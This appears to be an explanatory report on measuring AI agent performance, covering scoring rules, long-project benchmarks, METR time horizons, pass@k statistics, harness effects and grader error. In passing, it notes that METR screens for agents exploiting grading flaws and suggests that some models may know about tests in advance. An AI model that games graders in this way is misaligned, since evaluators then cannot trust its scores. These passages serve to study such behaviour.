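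The rule depends on the experts listing the must-haves correctly. As a check, Vidgen and colleagues had other experts carry out 96 of the tasks from scratch. This exposed minor problems with the instructions, criteria or background data in 10% of those tasks, and the team fixed them. The rule also discards information about quality. For example, a legal memo could contain every essential point and still be so badly organised that a partner would send it back.

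### Partial credit or all or nothing?

Partial credit would distinguish a near miss, like the Sphinx patch, from an empty submission, when both would otherwise score zero. Jang and colleagues argue that pass rates understate what agents can do, because the best agents meet most of the criteria even on tasks they fail.

Partial credit can also reveal differences between weak agents that rarely complete anything. MiniMax-M3 fully passed one BlenderWorld task and Qwen3.8-27B passed three, a difference that could easily be luck. Their criterion scores were 29% and 50%, a gap much less likely to be due to chance. Partial credit can show improvement in a single model too. When Jang and colleagues gave the small model Qwen3.5 35B-A3B better tools for its phone errands, its criterion score rose from 33% to 68% while its pass rate rose from 13% to 25%. Vidgen and colleagues note that the share of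 criteria met can be more informative for training because it rewards partial progress. A model that learned only from full passes would get almost no feedback on tasks it nearly always fails.

Partial progress sometimes turns into completed work. On iOSWorld tasks that depend on the user's habits and history, Claude Opus 4.6 had completed 17% by step 30 and 54% by step 50. The pass rate at step 30 did not reflect how much of the remaining work was under way.

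An output that misses only one criterion may still be far from complete. Fang and colleagues warn that a single criterion in BlenderWorld can combine several conditions, so such an output may be hard to repair. In one scene, GPT-6 Astra represented two people in a field as flat pictures facing the camera, which vanish when seen from the side. Someone would have to model both people from scratch to fix this.

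The person who receives the work also has to find the flaw, and may not have the list of criteria that a benchmark's grader uses to mark what failed. Even an agent that knows what it got wrong may not be able to correct it. Ding and colleagues told models which checks they had failed and let them try again. On the tasks in this experiment, the full-pass rate rose from 38% to 46% for Claude Opus 4.5 and from 21% to 38% for ChatGLM-4.6, which improved the most. The feedback helped all four models tested, but each still failed more than half of the tasks.

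The main argument for all-or-nothing scoring is that it measures how likely the agent is to finish the task, which is what a person delegating it wants to know. It is also less sensitive to how the designer divides up the requirements. Suppose a task has two requirements, to refund the right amount and to send a properly formatted email. Under partial credit, an agent that sends a perfect email but refunds the wrong amount scores 50%. If the designer splits the formatting requirement into nine checks, the same work scores 90%, but all-or-nothing scoring counts it as a failure in both cases.

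Wang and colleagues defend their all-or-nothing headline score with the usual objection to grading individual steps, that it can penalise valid but unforeseen solutions. That gives little reason to choose all-or-nothing scoring over partial credit here, since both scores can come from tests of the final result. An incomplete or mistaken test does more harm under all-or-nothing scoring, where it can make the agent fail the whole task instead of losing a sixth of the credit.

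This sensitivity to errors is the most serious problem with full-pass rates on long checklists, and it applies to graders' errors as well as agents'. If a grader wrongly failed just 1% of the checks an agent had met, and its errors were independent, it would reject about 28% of flawless OctoBench attempts, because 0.99 to the power of 33 is about 0.72. The same errors would lower the criterion score by only one point. When Ding and colleagues compared their LLM judge with two human experts on about 200 checks, it agreed with them 81.5% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 91% of the time. The sample had equal numbers of passes and failures, so these figures don't give the error rate in normal use. They suggest that Claude Opus 4.5's full-pass rate of 28.1% is much less certain than its criterion score of 85.6%. The true full-pass rate could be higher or lower, since judges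 also pass work that they should fail.

An all-or-nothing score also depends on which requirements are on the list. Adding a cosmetic item can lower the full-pass rate but cannot raise it, so a low rate on a list of 33 mixed checks is weaker evidence of unusable work than a low rate on four must-haves. A full-pass rate is therefore most useful when the list follows the APEX-Agents rule and cosmetic criteria are scored separately. Developers who want to improve an agent can use the share of criteria met. Fang and colleagues report how many attempts missed one, two or more criteria, which shows how the misses are distributed across attempts.

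The choice of score can change which agent looks better. On the single-message tasks in Bank-World, Claude Opus 5.5 completed more attempts than Gemini 4 Argon, by 84 to 77, but Gemini had the higher average score because 28 of its attempts earned partial credit, compared with four for Claude. With only 25 tasks, neither difference is large enough to show which model is better. Bank-World gives partial credit only to attempts that meet every mandatory requirement, so if the differences held up, a bank with staff to finish the remaining work might prefer Gemini, while one that wanted to hand over the whole job would do better with Claude.

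## Do completed steps add up to a completed project?

Suppose a project takes 100 steps and an agent gets each step right 99% of the time. If any mistake ruins the project, and mistakes are independent, the agent completes about 37% of such projects (0.99^100). The chance of meeting every criterion on a list follows the same formula, but steps differ from criteria because they come in order. A mistake at step 10 can spoil the 90 steps after it, though the agent can also notice and repair the mistake during those steps.

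If the agent repairs nine in ten of its mistakes, only one step in 1,000 does lasting damage, and the completion rate rises to 0.999^100, or about 90%. In general, an agent that makes a mistake in a share e of its steps, and repairs a share r of those mistakes, completes a project of n steps with probability

(1 − e(1 − r))^n

Halving the number of mistakes has the same effect on the completion rate as halving the share that go unrepaired. An agent that gets 2% of its steps wrong but repairs 95% of its mistakes completes 90% of 100-step projects. One that gets only 0.5% of its steps wrong but repairs nothing completes 61%.

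In real projects, many mistakes do no harm, and a repair takes time and can introduce new mistakes. Some mistakes are much easier to notice than others. A mistyped file name produces an error message at once, whereas a wrong interest rate in a spreadsheet looks like any other number. If the agent notices the wrong rate only after writing a report based on the spreadsheet, it has to correct the report too. A benchmark can measure how mistakes carry over in this way only if later tasks use the agent's own earlier work, and most benchmarks supply fresh files for every task.

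### Eleven projects in DeliverBench

*DeliverBench* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on projects in which they had to continue from their own earlier work. Thirteen experts, including lawyers and investment bankers, supplied records of real projects that had lasted weeks or months. The team used these records to build 11 projects with 150 subtasks. Four are in finance, two are in medicine, and one each is in law, audit, strategy, interior design and data operations.

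The agent keeps the same folder of files and the same session throughout a project, and it has up to four hours for each subtask. Nobody replaces its faulty files with correct ones. New material also keeps arriving. Of the 661 input files, 64% reach the agent after the project has started, and simulated clients and reviewers comment on the documents it has actually submitted. (Changes of this kind also test an agent's steerability.)

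In one project, the agent helps a digital infrastructure company refinance its debt. It examines the company's earnings, permits, equipment and taxes, and uses the findings to propose financing terms. It puts the terms into a financial model, which it later revises to compare two scenarios. If it forgot to update an assumption in the model, the scenarios will be wrong too. Simulated lenders ask questions about the documents the agent sent them, so two agents can face different questions. After 13 subtasks, the agent hands over six files for the signing.

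Liu and colleagues scored this work in two ways. The subtask score rates each submission on the information the agent had at the time. The final score rates the agent's final package, including the quality of each file, whether the files agree with one another, and whether the recipient could act on the whole package. An LLM judge decides each criterion, and a program combines the weighted results into a score from 0 to 100. Certain fatal errors set the final score to zero.

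| Model | Average subtask score | Average final score | Packages scoring at least 75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.8 | 65.0 | 4 of 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 76.7 | 63.7 | 4 of 11 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 73.2 | 60.4 | 1 of 11 |
| Kimi K3 | 70.7 | 59.4 | 1 of 11 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 73.9 | 58.2 | 0 of 11 |
| GLM 5.2 | 63.0 | 44.5 | 0 of 11 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 58.1 | 40.4 | 0 of 11 |

Every model's final score was lower than its subtask score, by between 11.3 and 18.5 points. Each of the seven models attempted 11 projects, and the final score was lower in 69 of those 77 attempts. A subtask needed a score of at least 90 to pass. Claude Opus 5 passed half of its subtasks, and GPT-5.6 Sol passed 36%. No model delivered a final package that scored 90, and only ten of the 77 packages reached 75, the lower threshold that Liu and colleagues set for them.

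Four of the eight exceptions came from one project, a study of stock-index futures that has only six subtasks, the fewest in the benchmark. That fits the idea that problems build up over a long project, but one short project is weak evidence.

### Why the final packages scored lower

The files in the final packages were weaker than the subtask scores would suggest. The final score also covers requirements that the subtask scores do not, such as agreement between files, but these can't explain the gap because the agents did comparatively well on them. Depending on the model, the average score was 51 to 73 for agreement between files and 56 to 74 for the package as a whole, but only 38 to 66 for the quality of the individual files.

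Inherited errors probably account for part of this, but it is hard to say how much. The judge applied only 1,150 of the 3,828 subtask criteria to the final files, and those may have been harder than the rest. Information had also changed since the agent first wrote many of the files, so a document that was right in the second week of the project could be wrong by the end. DeliverBench does not isolate the effect of inherited errors, which would require giving agents correct versions of their earlier files and measuring how much their later work improved.

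Its case studies do show how errors survive. In one project, GLM 5.2 examined a manufacturing group's finances for an investor. Partway through, new feedback corrected a payment due in 2026 from 48.4 million yuan to 42.5 million. GLM 5.2 entered the new amount in the workbook's change note but left the old one in the schedule of capital spending, so the forecast was based on a payment that was 5.9 million yuan too high. Anyone who read only the change note would have thought the agent had fixed the problem.

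In an audit project, after reviewers raised several issues, all seven agents met the four criteria that addressed those issues directly. But only four agents carried the changes through to the other affected documents, and only one documented them so that a reader could trace them from file to file. The agents could evidently understand and record a correction, but they were much less reliable at working out what else it changed.

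Every model's packages also scored highest on completeness, which averaged 76, while usability averaged 54. An agent can produce every required document and still leave the recipient unsure what to do next. In the data project, Gemini 3.8 Flash wrote in its closing memo that some calibration data had arrived, but its task register still listed the missing data as the reason for the delay. A colleague who relied on the register would have looked for data the team already had.

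### A missing workbook and its repair

Claude Opus 5 provided the clearest case of recovery, in an investigation of suspicious payments through a supply chain. The second of 14 subtasks called for a workbook that matched bank transactions with business records. The agent didn't submit one and scored zero. During the third subtask, it found that the workbook was missing and that its later analysis would refer to it. It rebuilt the workbook, with 3,327 rows of transactions, from data it had extracted earlier. Its final package scored 84.1, the best of the seven on that project.

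The average subtask score gives no credit for this repair, because the second subtask still counts as zero. Claude averaged 86.4 over the 14 subtasks, which means it averaged 93 on the other 13. A benchmark of separate tasks would have recorded the failure but not the repair. But the repair mattered to the client, because the workbook existed by the time anyone needed it.

The missing workbook was a relatively easy mistake to discover, because anyone following the reference to it would find no file. The old payment amount was harder to notice, because its schedule was complete and the formulas worked. GLM 5.2 could have found that error only by checking where else the corrected number appeared. Agents are therefore likely to recover from some kinds of mistake much more often than others, so no single value of r in the formula above would describe their recovery rate.

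DeliverBench is too small to rank the best models. Claude Opus 5 beat GPT-5.6 Sol by 1.3 points overall and on seven of the 11 projects, but each model attempted each project only once. A single zero can move a model's average by several points. Kimi K3, for example, scored zero on the refinancing project, presumably because of a fatal error. If it had scored 37, the average of the other six models, it would have placed third instead of fourth.

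The judge was GPT-5.6 Luna, which is from the same family as one of the models it graded. Experts agreed with 93% of its decisions, but the check included only three final packages, all by GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models, so the scores are out of date as a measure of what agents can do. The gap between subtasks and final packages is harder to dismiss because it appeared for all seven models.

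### METR's time horizon

Another way to study long work is to give agents tasks of many lengths and find out where they begin to fail. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, does this with tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It measures a task's length by how long a skilled human takes to complete it. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR defines an agent's 50% time horizon as the task length at which it predicts the agent will succeed half the time.

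METR first pays professionals with about five years' experience, on average, to attempt the tasks under roughly the same conditions as the agents. It takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts as the task's length. (For two attempts of one hour and four hours, the geometric mean is two hours.) Where it has no reliable times, it uses estimates. Each agent then attempts each task six times. Reviewers look for attempts in which the agent exploited a flaw in the grading, and METR fits an S-shaped logistic curve to the results. In a simple form, the curve is

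chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

where t is the human time, h is the 50% time horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half. Suppose that h is five hours and b is 1. The agent would then have an 80% chance on tasks of 75 minutes and a 20% chance on tasks of 20 hours. For a 99% chance, the task would have to take a human only about three minutes. METR publishes 80% horizons as well as 50% ones, but no 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more tasks, and very short ones.

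Accumulated mistakes can't be the whole explanation for this falling curve, though they would produce one like it. METR examined GPT-5's results on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, when it put the model's horizon at two hours and 17 minutes. The agent succeeded in all six attempts on about a third of the tasks, failed all six on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. With an even chance on every attempt, it would have succeeded all six times on only one task in 64. So most of its failures were not random slips. Longer tasks are more likely to include something the agent can't do at all, and it will fail those tasks even if it is good at repairing slips.

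### Current estimates

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gave new estimates based on 228 tasks. Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (March 2026) added the figure for Claude Opus 4.6.

| Model | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| o3 | 2.0 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2.0 to 8.0 hours |
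| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

According to the January estimates, the longest horizon had doubled every 131 days since 2023. The intervals widen towards the bottom of the table because METR had few tasks that the best agents failed. Only 31 of the 228 tasks would take a human eight hours or more, and METR had timed humans on five of those. In May, METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

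METR then built a set of longer, more open-ended tasks, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published the results on November 20 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the best models, including GPT-6 Astra, can now complete tasks that take a human about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Most of the human completion times for the new tasks are estimates.

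The speed of improvement is better established than the horizon of any one model. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a consistent error in the human times, as large as the typical difference between two people, would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. In March, METR (2026) corrected a technical mistake in how it fitted the curve, which lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%, so the January figures for the newer models in the table are probably somewhat high.

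A doubling of the time horizon does not always represent the same amount of progress either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) dropped the assumption that tasks get steadily harder for AI as the logarithm of the human time increases. Two-minute tasks were almost as hard for AI as 30-minute tasks, and difficulty rose steadily only outside that range. Going from a horizon of three minutes to one of 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

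### What a one-week horizon leaves out

A one-week horizon refers to how long tasks take humans, not how long an agent works on its own. METR says that agents are typically several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete. An agent with a one-week horizon may still be unable to do everything an employee does in a week. METR's human testers came to each task without background, much as a new hire or a freelancer would. An experienced employee who already knows the project might need far less time for the same task, so a week of that employee's work can include much more than a one-week task in METR's set. METR also expects horizons to vary enormously between fields. Whether human time predicts difficulty in freelance work, for example, is a separate question.

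The length of a task also differs from the amount of work in it. By METR's definition, 1,000 one-hour maths problems are a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because 1,000 people could each do one. A long task can't easily be split up, such as debugging a complicated system in which each repair reveals another fault. A DeliverBench project is long in this sense, but METR's usual tasks lack some of its difficulties because they are self-contained and clearly specified, and a program can check the result.

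METR describes its tasks as "cleaner" than real work, which tends to involve other people and goals that no program can score. In its original study, agents did worse on the messier tasks. METR later found that agents' performance also dropped substantially when graders judged the work as a whole, as in its reviews of agents' code, instead of relying on automatic tests.

The November update included a few tasks that depend on judgment. In one, models had to design a new AI evaluation, and METR's researchers decided whether they would use it. The researchers found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. However, Faisal reports that METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on designing evaluations, while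 a year earlier every model had been "clearly below the bar".

Figures from inside AI companies suggest a large gap between METR's tasks and everyday work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), as cited in Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), reports that agents completed 46% of the company's two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. On METR's tasks, the best agents succeed about as often when the work would take a person a full working week, more than ten times as long. The comparison is rough because the tasks differ, and the models and methods of estimating human time may differ too.

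Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimates an even larger gap. Naam calculates that, at an 80% success rate, time horizons projected from METR's data are 33 times as long as the horizon inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one inside Google. But METR did not measure the projected horizons. They were converted from the models' scores on a general capability index, so some of the difference may come from the conversion.

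## How much does a score depend on the harness and on repeated attempts?

An agent that succeeds in half its attempts can be useful to someone who can try again and recognise a good result, but it is much less useful to someone who has to rely on the first attempt. Two measures describe these situations. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k (read "pass hat k") is the chance that all k succeed. When k is 1, both equal the ordinary pass rate, pass@1.

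To estimate them, evaluators run each task n times and count the successes, c. They then work out what would happen if they picked k of those n attempts at random:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, and it is zero when b is larger than a. So C(n − c, k) is the number of selections that contain only failures, and C(c, k) is the number that contain only successes. The benchmark's score is the average over all tasks. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced the first formula, and *τ-bench* (Yao and colleagues) introduced pass^k.

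Suppose an agent succeeds in six of eight attempts at a task, for an ordinary pass rate of 75%. If k is 4, there are 70 ways to pick four of the eight attempts, and 15 of them contain only successes, so pass^4 is 15/70, or 21%. Pass@4 is 100%, because only two attempts failed and any four must therefore include a success.

Raising the pass rate to the fourth power is simpler but biased, and gives 32% here instead of 21%. Chen and colleagues show the same kind of bias for pass@k. For example, an agent with an even chance of success on each attempt has a true pass^2 of 25%. If it makes two attempts, its observed pass rate will be 0% a quarter of the time, 50% half the time and 100% a quarter of the time, and the squares of those rates average 37.5%. The formula above gives 100% when both attempts succeed and 0% otherwise, so it averages the correct 25%.

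Pass@k suits a user who can check results, such as a programmer with a thorough set of tests. Chen and colleagues gave an early coding model, Codex-S, 100 attempts at each of 164 short programming problems. It solved 37.7% of the problems with a single attempt and 77.5% when the tests were used to choose among the 100 attempts. Choosing the attempt to which the model had given the highest average probability solved only 44.5%, so most of the benefit of the extra attempts depended on having the tests.

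Pass^k suits a user who can't check the agent's work, or can't undo its mistakes, and needs the same kind of request to go right every time. Yao and colleagues proposed it for customer service. Their best agent, which ran on GPT-4o, handled about 61% of a shop's requests correctly in a single attempt, but only about 25% correctly in all eight attempts. A shop that used this agent would satisfy about 61% of its customers if their requests were like those in the test. The 25% is closer to the share of requests the shop could hand over without supervision. For a task that someone delegates only once, the ordinary pass rate is the relevant measure.

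### ShellBench

*ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison of models, harnesses and repeated attempts. The researchers sorted more than ten million requests to personal assistants into groups, and developers built 100 everyday tasks from descriptions of these groups. The agent typically gets a request of about 43 words and a workspace with nearly 200 files, some of them out of date or irrelevant. An LLM judge grades 90 of the tasks against a total of 721 criteria, and test scripts grade the other ten. Each task gets full credit or none.

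The team tested 19 models in five harnesses (Pi, Hermes, OpenClaw, Claude Code and Codex), leaving out one pairing for technical reasons. Each of the 94 pairings attempted every task three times at each of three levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model thinks before it acts. That makes 84,600 attempts. The table gives the average pass rate of each of the five best models, and its pass rates in its best and worst harnesses:

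| Model | Average | Best harness | Worst harness | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.5% | Pi, 65.3% | Claude Code, 55.4% | 9.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 61.9% | Hermes, 65.3% | OpenClaw and Codex, 60.0% | 5.3 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 61.4% | Hermes, 64.7% | Claude Code, 53.2% | 11.5 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 58.8% | Pi and Hermes, 60.6% | Claude Code, 56.6% | 4.0 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58.7% | Codex, 63.7% | Claude Code, 54.1% | 9.6 |

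Across the 18 models that ran in every harness, the choice of model affected scores far more than the choice of harness. The median gap between the best and worst models in the same harness was 47.9 points, while the median gap between a single model's best and worst harnesses was 8.3 points. Among the top five models, however, the gap was 7.9 points across models and 9.6 points across harnesses.

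The first of those two figures is small partly because the five best models are bound to have similar scores. But people choosing an agent are usually choosing between good models, and for them the harness can matter as much as the model. No harness was best for every model. The five harnesses' average scores were all between 42% and 45%, and OpenClaw, which several of the researchers maintain, was in the middle. All five OpenAI models in the study did worst in Claude Code, Anthropic's harness, but only the weakest did best in OpenAI's own harness, Codex.

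The harness also affects cost. GPT-6 Astra cost an estimated $1.94 per attempt in OpenClaw and $0.60 in Pi, where it passed slightly more often. Switching models can save even more. GPT-6.1 Sol cost $0.19 per attempt on average, about a sixth as much as GPT-6 Astra, and its pass rate was only 1.1 points lower.

### Easy tasks, hard tasks and luck

Across ShellBench, 42.9% of attempts passed. The agent passed at least once in 59.9% of the groups of three attempts and all three times in 26.5%. If each attempt had independently had a 42.9% chance of passing, those figures would have been about 81% and 8%.

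| Result of three attempts | If all attempts had the same chance | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| None passed | 19% | 40.1% |
| One or two passed | 73% | 33.4% |
| All passed | 8% | 26.5% |

Two-thirds of the groups of three attempts had the same result every time, so the outcome depended mostly on the agent and the task, and less on luck. Differences between strong and weak models explain some of this, but the pattern also holds within a single model. GPT-6 Astra passed 62.5% of its attempts. If every attempt had the same chance of passing, it would have passed at least once in 95% of groups and all three times in 24%. The actual figures were 75.1% and 48.8%, because some tasks were easy for it and others were nearly out of reach.

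Trying again therefore helps the user less than the pass rate suggests. Two-thirds of GPT-6 Astra's failed attempts were in groups where all three attempts failed. On the other hand, the agent is more dependable on the tasks it can do. A user who learns which tasks those are can delegate them with some confidence, although about a quarter of the groups had mixed results even for this model. Inconsistency in the judge may account for some of the mixed results.

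### Did the agents choose a dinner venue?

In one task, the user asks for a short text note that picks one restaurant for Zainab and three friends that evening. The workspace has 180 files. A saved web page shows one restaurant as open, but a later email says it is closed for a private event. Another restaurant has two branches, and the free table is at the wrong one. One guest can't eat shellfish and another can't eat sesame. The right answer is Kesar Kitchen, where there is already a booking.

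The agent chose the right venue in 828 of 846 attempts, but only 220 attempts passed. Another 518 failed on a single criterion about naming sources. The agent was asked for "the exact files you used for the decisive budget/timing call". To pass, its note had to name five particular records: a group chat, a calendar, a list of past bills, the booking confirmation and a list of vouchers.

There is a good case for failing those 518 attempts, because an assistant that leaves out sources the user asked for hasn't finished the task. The user would need the sources to check the answer, especially since an old web page in the folder contradicts one of the facts.

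But any of these notes would have been enough for Zainab and her friends to go to dinner. One more message would get the missing file names, and the wait would harm nobody. The user also didn't specify that there were five files to name. An agent that named the three it found decisive arguably did what the user asked, but in an attempt that Koc and colleagues reproduce, Claude Opus 5.5 failed because it left out two of the five.

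The fairest verdict probably depends on how many files the note named. A note that named none ignored part of the request, but nearly anybody would accept one that named most of them. The published counts don't distinguish between these cases. If all 518 had passed, the pass rate on this task would have been 87% instead of 26%. Similar criteria appear in 77 of the 100 tasks, so ShellBench's overall pass rate may be quite sensitive to how strictly the judge applies them.

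### Safety failures and missing records

More than half of the 721 criteria concern safety, such as not revealing private information or not recommending a payment that has already been made. The agent failed at least one safety criterion in 17.1% of all attempts and in 11.2% of those that met every correctness criterion. Across all attempts, the failure rate varied much more by model (from 9.4% for GPT-6 Astra to 26.1% for GLM-5.3 Flash) than by harness (from 16.1% to 18.1%).

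These figures don't measure harm. The criterion that agents failed most often, in 646 of 846 attempts, required a plan to cover a child's school pickup, and an agent could fail it just by not mentioning the pickup. ShellBench doesn't rate how serious each failure is, and when people reviewed 17 of the safety failures that the judge reported, they agreed with only ten.

Koc and colleagues also acknowledge that they have no final list of which attempts they counted, which they repeated and which technical faults affected. Their archived results reproduce the published pass rates for only 79 of the 94 pairings. They also can't say why 940 attempts failed every criterion, though the agent may have delivered nothing in those cases.

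That last gap affects the comparison of harnesses. More than half of the 940 attempts came from four pairings. Gemini 4 Carbon, for example, failed every criterion in about 13% to 14% of its attempts in Pi and Claude Code, but in under 2% in every other harness. This looks more like a technical problem than a lack of ability. Without the attempts that failed every criterion, Gemini's pass rates in Pi and Claude Code would be about 63% and 62%, instead of 55% and 54%. The typical spread across harnesses for the top five models would then fall from 9.6 points to about 5, and the spread across models would also be about 5.

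### When does the harness matter?

Other studies disagree about the size of harness effects. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) gives the example of Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 45.9% on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Pro in a standard harness and 55.4% in Claude Code. But *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026), which compares agents on many benchmarks, found that average effects ranged 5.2 times as widely across models as across harnesses.

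Averages like these can hide large effects in opposite directions. *Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) ran five models in four harnesses on 63 tasks from Terminal-Bench 4.0. Claude Opus 5 passed 36 tasks in the OpenHands harness but only 19 in Pi, while GPT-6 Astra passed 31 in OpenHands and 38 in Pi. Each result comes from a single attempt per task, so Claude's five-task lead in OpenHands could be luck, but GPT's 19-task lead in Pi is much less likely to be.

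The trajectories contain some possible causes of these differences. Pi sets no time limit on shell commands unless the model asks for one. GPT-6 Astra usually set its own limits, but in 34 attempts by various models, a command never finished and the agent waited until its time ran out. OpenHands stops an agent that repeats the same failing action. This ended 55 attempts, 48 of them by Kimi K3, which kept trying to edit a file without supplying the new text. On one task, Kimi had already finished its design when OpenHands stopped it, and the same design passed in two other harnesses. A harness can therefore affect whether a model passes a task it is able to do, depending on which mistakes the model tends to make.

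Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, asked whether changing the harness changes results more than running the same agent again. They tested seven models in three harnesses on the 45 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that would take an engineer more than an hour. Rerunning an unchanged agent altered the result of a median of 13% of tasks. Changing the harness also altered a median of 13%, and changing the model altered a median of 26%. On a larger set of 445 tasks, most differences between harnesses were within five points.

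There were exceptions. With the model Qwen3.8-27B, the OpenCode harness scored eight to nine points lower than the others. This seems to be partly because OpenCode does not ask a model to continue when a response reaches the length limit, which happened in 34 attempts, 33 of which failed. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, however, OpenCode scored 14 points higher than one other harness on the hardest tasks.

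The two studies' results may differ because their tasks do. The long time limits in Terminal-Bench 4.0 leave more opportunity for a stuck command or an early stop to decide the result. Li and colleagues also did not repeat their runs, so the smaller differences they found could be noise. But both studies found that the best harness depends on the model, so a company that changes its model should retest its harness.

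The score also depends on the hardware that runs the harness. Anthropic found a six-point gap on Terminal-Bench 2.0 between the set-ups with the most and the least computing resources.

### Cost and reasoning effort

In the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (Kapoor et al., 2025), Claude models did better on a benchmark of web tasks with the Browser-Use harness, while OpenAI's models did better with SeeAct. One agent cost $1,577 to run on that benchmark and another cost $171, but their accuracy differed by only two points. The two agents used different models as well as different harnesses. Harnesses built for a particular benchmark beat a general-purpose one in 20 of 24 comparisons across two benchmarks, but they usually cost more.

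Harness costs are hard to predict because they depend on how the model behaves. Claude Code sends about 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions with every step, while the minimal harness mini-SWE-agent sends about 800. Liu and Han report that with GLM-5.3-Flash, Claude Code cost three to four times as much as the cheapest harness and did not clearly pass more tasks. But with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, mini-SWE-agent used the most tokens, because the model took 141 steps instead of 104 and the harness resent the growing history at each step.

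Kapoor and colleagues also found that more reasoning effort did not improve accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons. That result now looks dated, because 18 of the 19 models in ShellBench had a higher pass rate at their highest reasoning setting than at their lowest. The exception was Gemini 4 Carbon, and most of its decline came from Pi, where many of its attempts failed every criterion. GPT-6.2 Astra improved the most among the top models, from 50.5% to 66.4%. It ranks fourth in the overall table but first at the highest setting, so the ranking also depends on reasoning effort.

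### Running the same agent again

A second run gives a different score even if nothing changes. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran each of 12 configurations ten times on SWE-bench Verified. Each configuration's highest and lowest scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Turning off the deliberate randomness in how the models choose words did not help, because small variations in the computation remain. Two runs often diverged within the first few percent of the text, and the agent then followed a different strategy in each.

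Many published improvements are only two or three points, so a single run can't establish them. In *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), Bjarnason and colleagues calculated that detecting a two-point gain takes about nine runs and a one-point gain about 36. A gain half as large takes four times as many runs to detect because random error shrinks with the square root of the number of runs.

More capable agents are not necessarily more consistent. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models released over two years, running each task five times, and concluded that reliability had improved much less than accuracy. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Agents usually chose similar kinds of action from one run to the next but varied the order, and many did worse when the researchers paraphrased the instructions.

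Their measure of consistency can fall when an agent improves, though. For each task it is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed, so an agent that always fails gets a perfect score of 1. A better model that succeeds in four runs out of five on that task scores only 0.36, although every user would prefer it and its pass^k would be higher. The measure shows how predictable an agent is, so agents can become more useful without scoring higher on it. The tests also covered only two benchmarks, with one harness for each.

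On *E-Bench* (2026), which tests changes to data in real software products, Kimi K3 completed 87.6% of tasks at least once in three attempts but only 58.8% all three times (pass^3). Whether that is good enough depends on whether someone reviews the work before it takes effect. Rabanser and colleagues point out that coding assistants became popular despite being unreliable because programmers review what they produce. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time and fails unpredictably may be a good assistant, but if it issues refunds unsupervised, one customer in ten gets the wrong result.

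## When is the pass or fail verdict itself wrong?

A grader can pass work that does not do what the task required (a false pass) or fail work that does (a false failure). People can disagree about which verdicts are mistaken, as with the ShellBench notes that left out some file names. Even when a pass is correct, maintainers might not merge the code.

To see how mistakes affect a score, let p be the share of tasks that an agent really completes, a the share of good work that the grader rejects, and b the share of bad work that it accepts. The benchmark then reports

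reported rate = p(1 − a) + (1 − p)b

The company Datacurve estimated a and b for the coding benchmark SWE-Bench Pro, which it was comparing with another benchmark, DeepSWE. It had an LLM judge review agents' patches for 30 tasks. According to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*, SWE-Bench Pro's tests had rejected 24% of the correct patches and accepted 8.5% of the wrong ones. Those rates would have the following effect:

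| True completion rate | Good work that passes | Bad work that passes | Reported rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 15.2% | 6.8% | 22.0% |
| 50% | 38.0% | 4.3% | 42.3% |
| 80% | 60.8% | 1.7% | 62.5% |

The same grader slightly overrates the weakest agent and underrates the strongest by 17.5 points. The agents stay in the right order, but the 60-point gap between the best and the worst shrinks to about 40.

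The order is reliable only if a and b are the same for every agent, and they probably aren't. At these rates a perfect agent would score 76%, yet the best models reached 80.3% on SWE-Bench Pro, according to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. The discrepancy may be due to Datacurve's small sample, but some models may also have information about the tests that isn't in the task descriptions.

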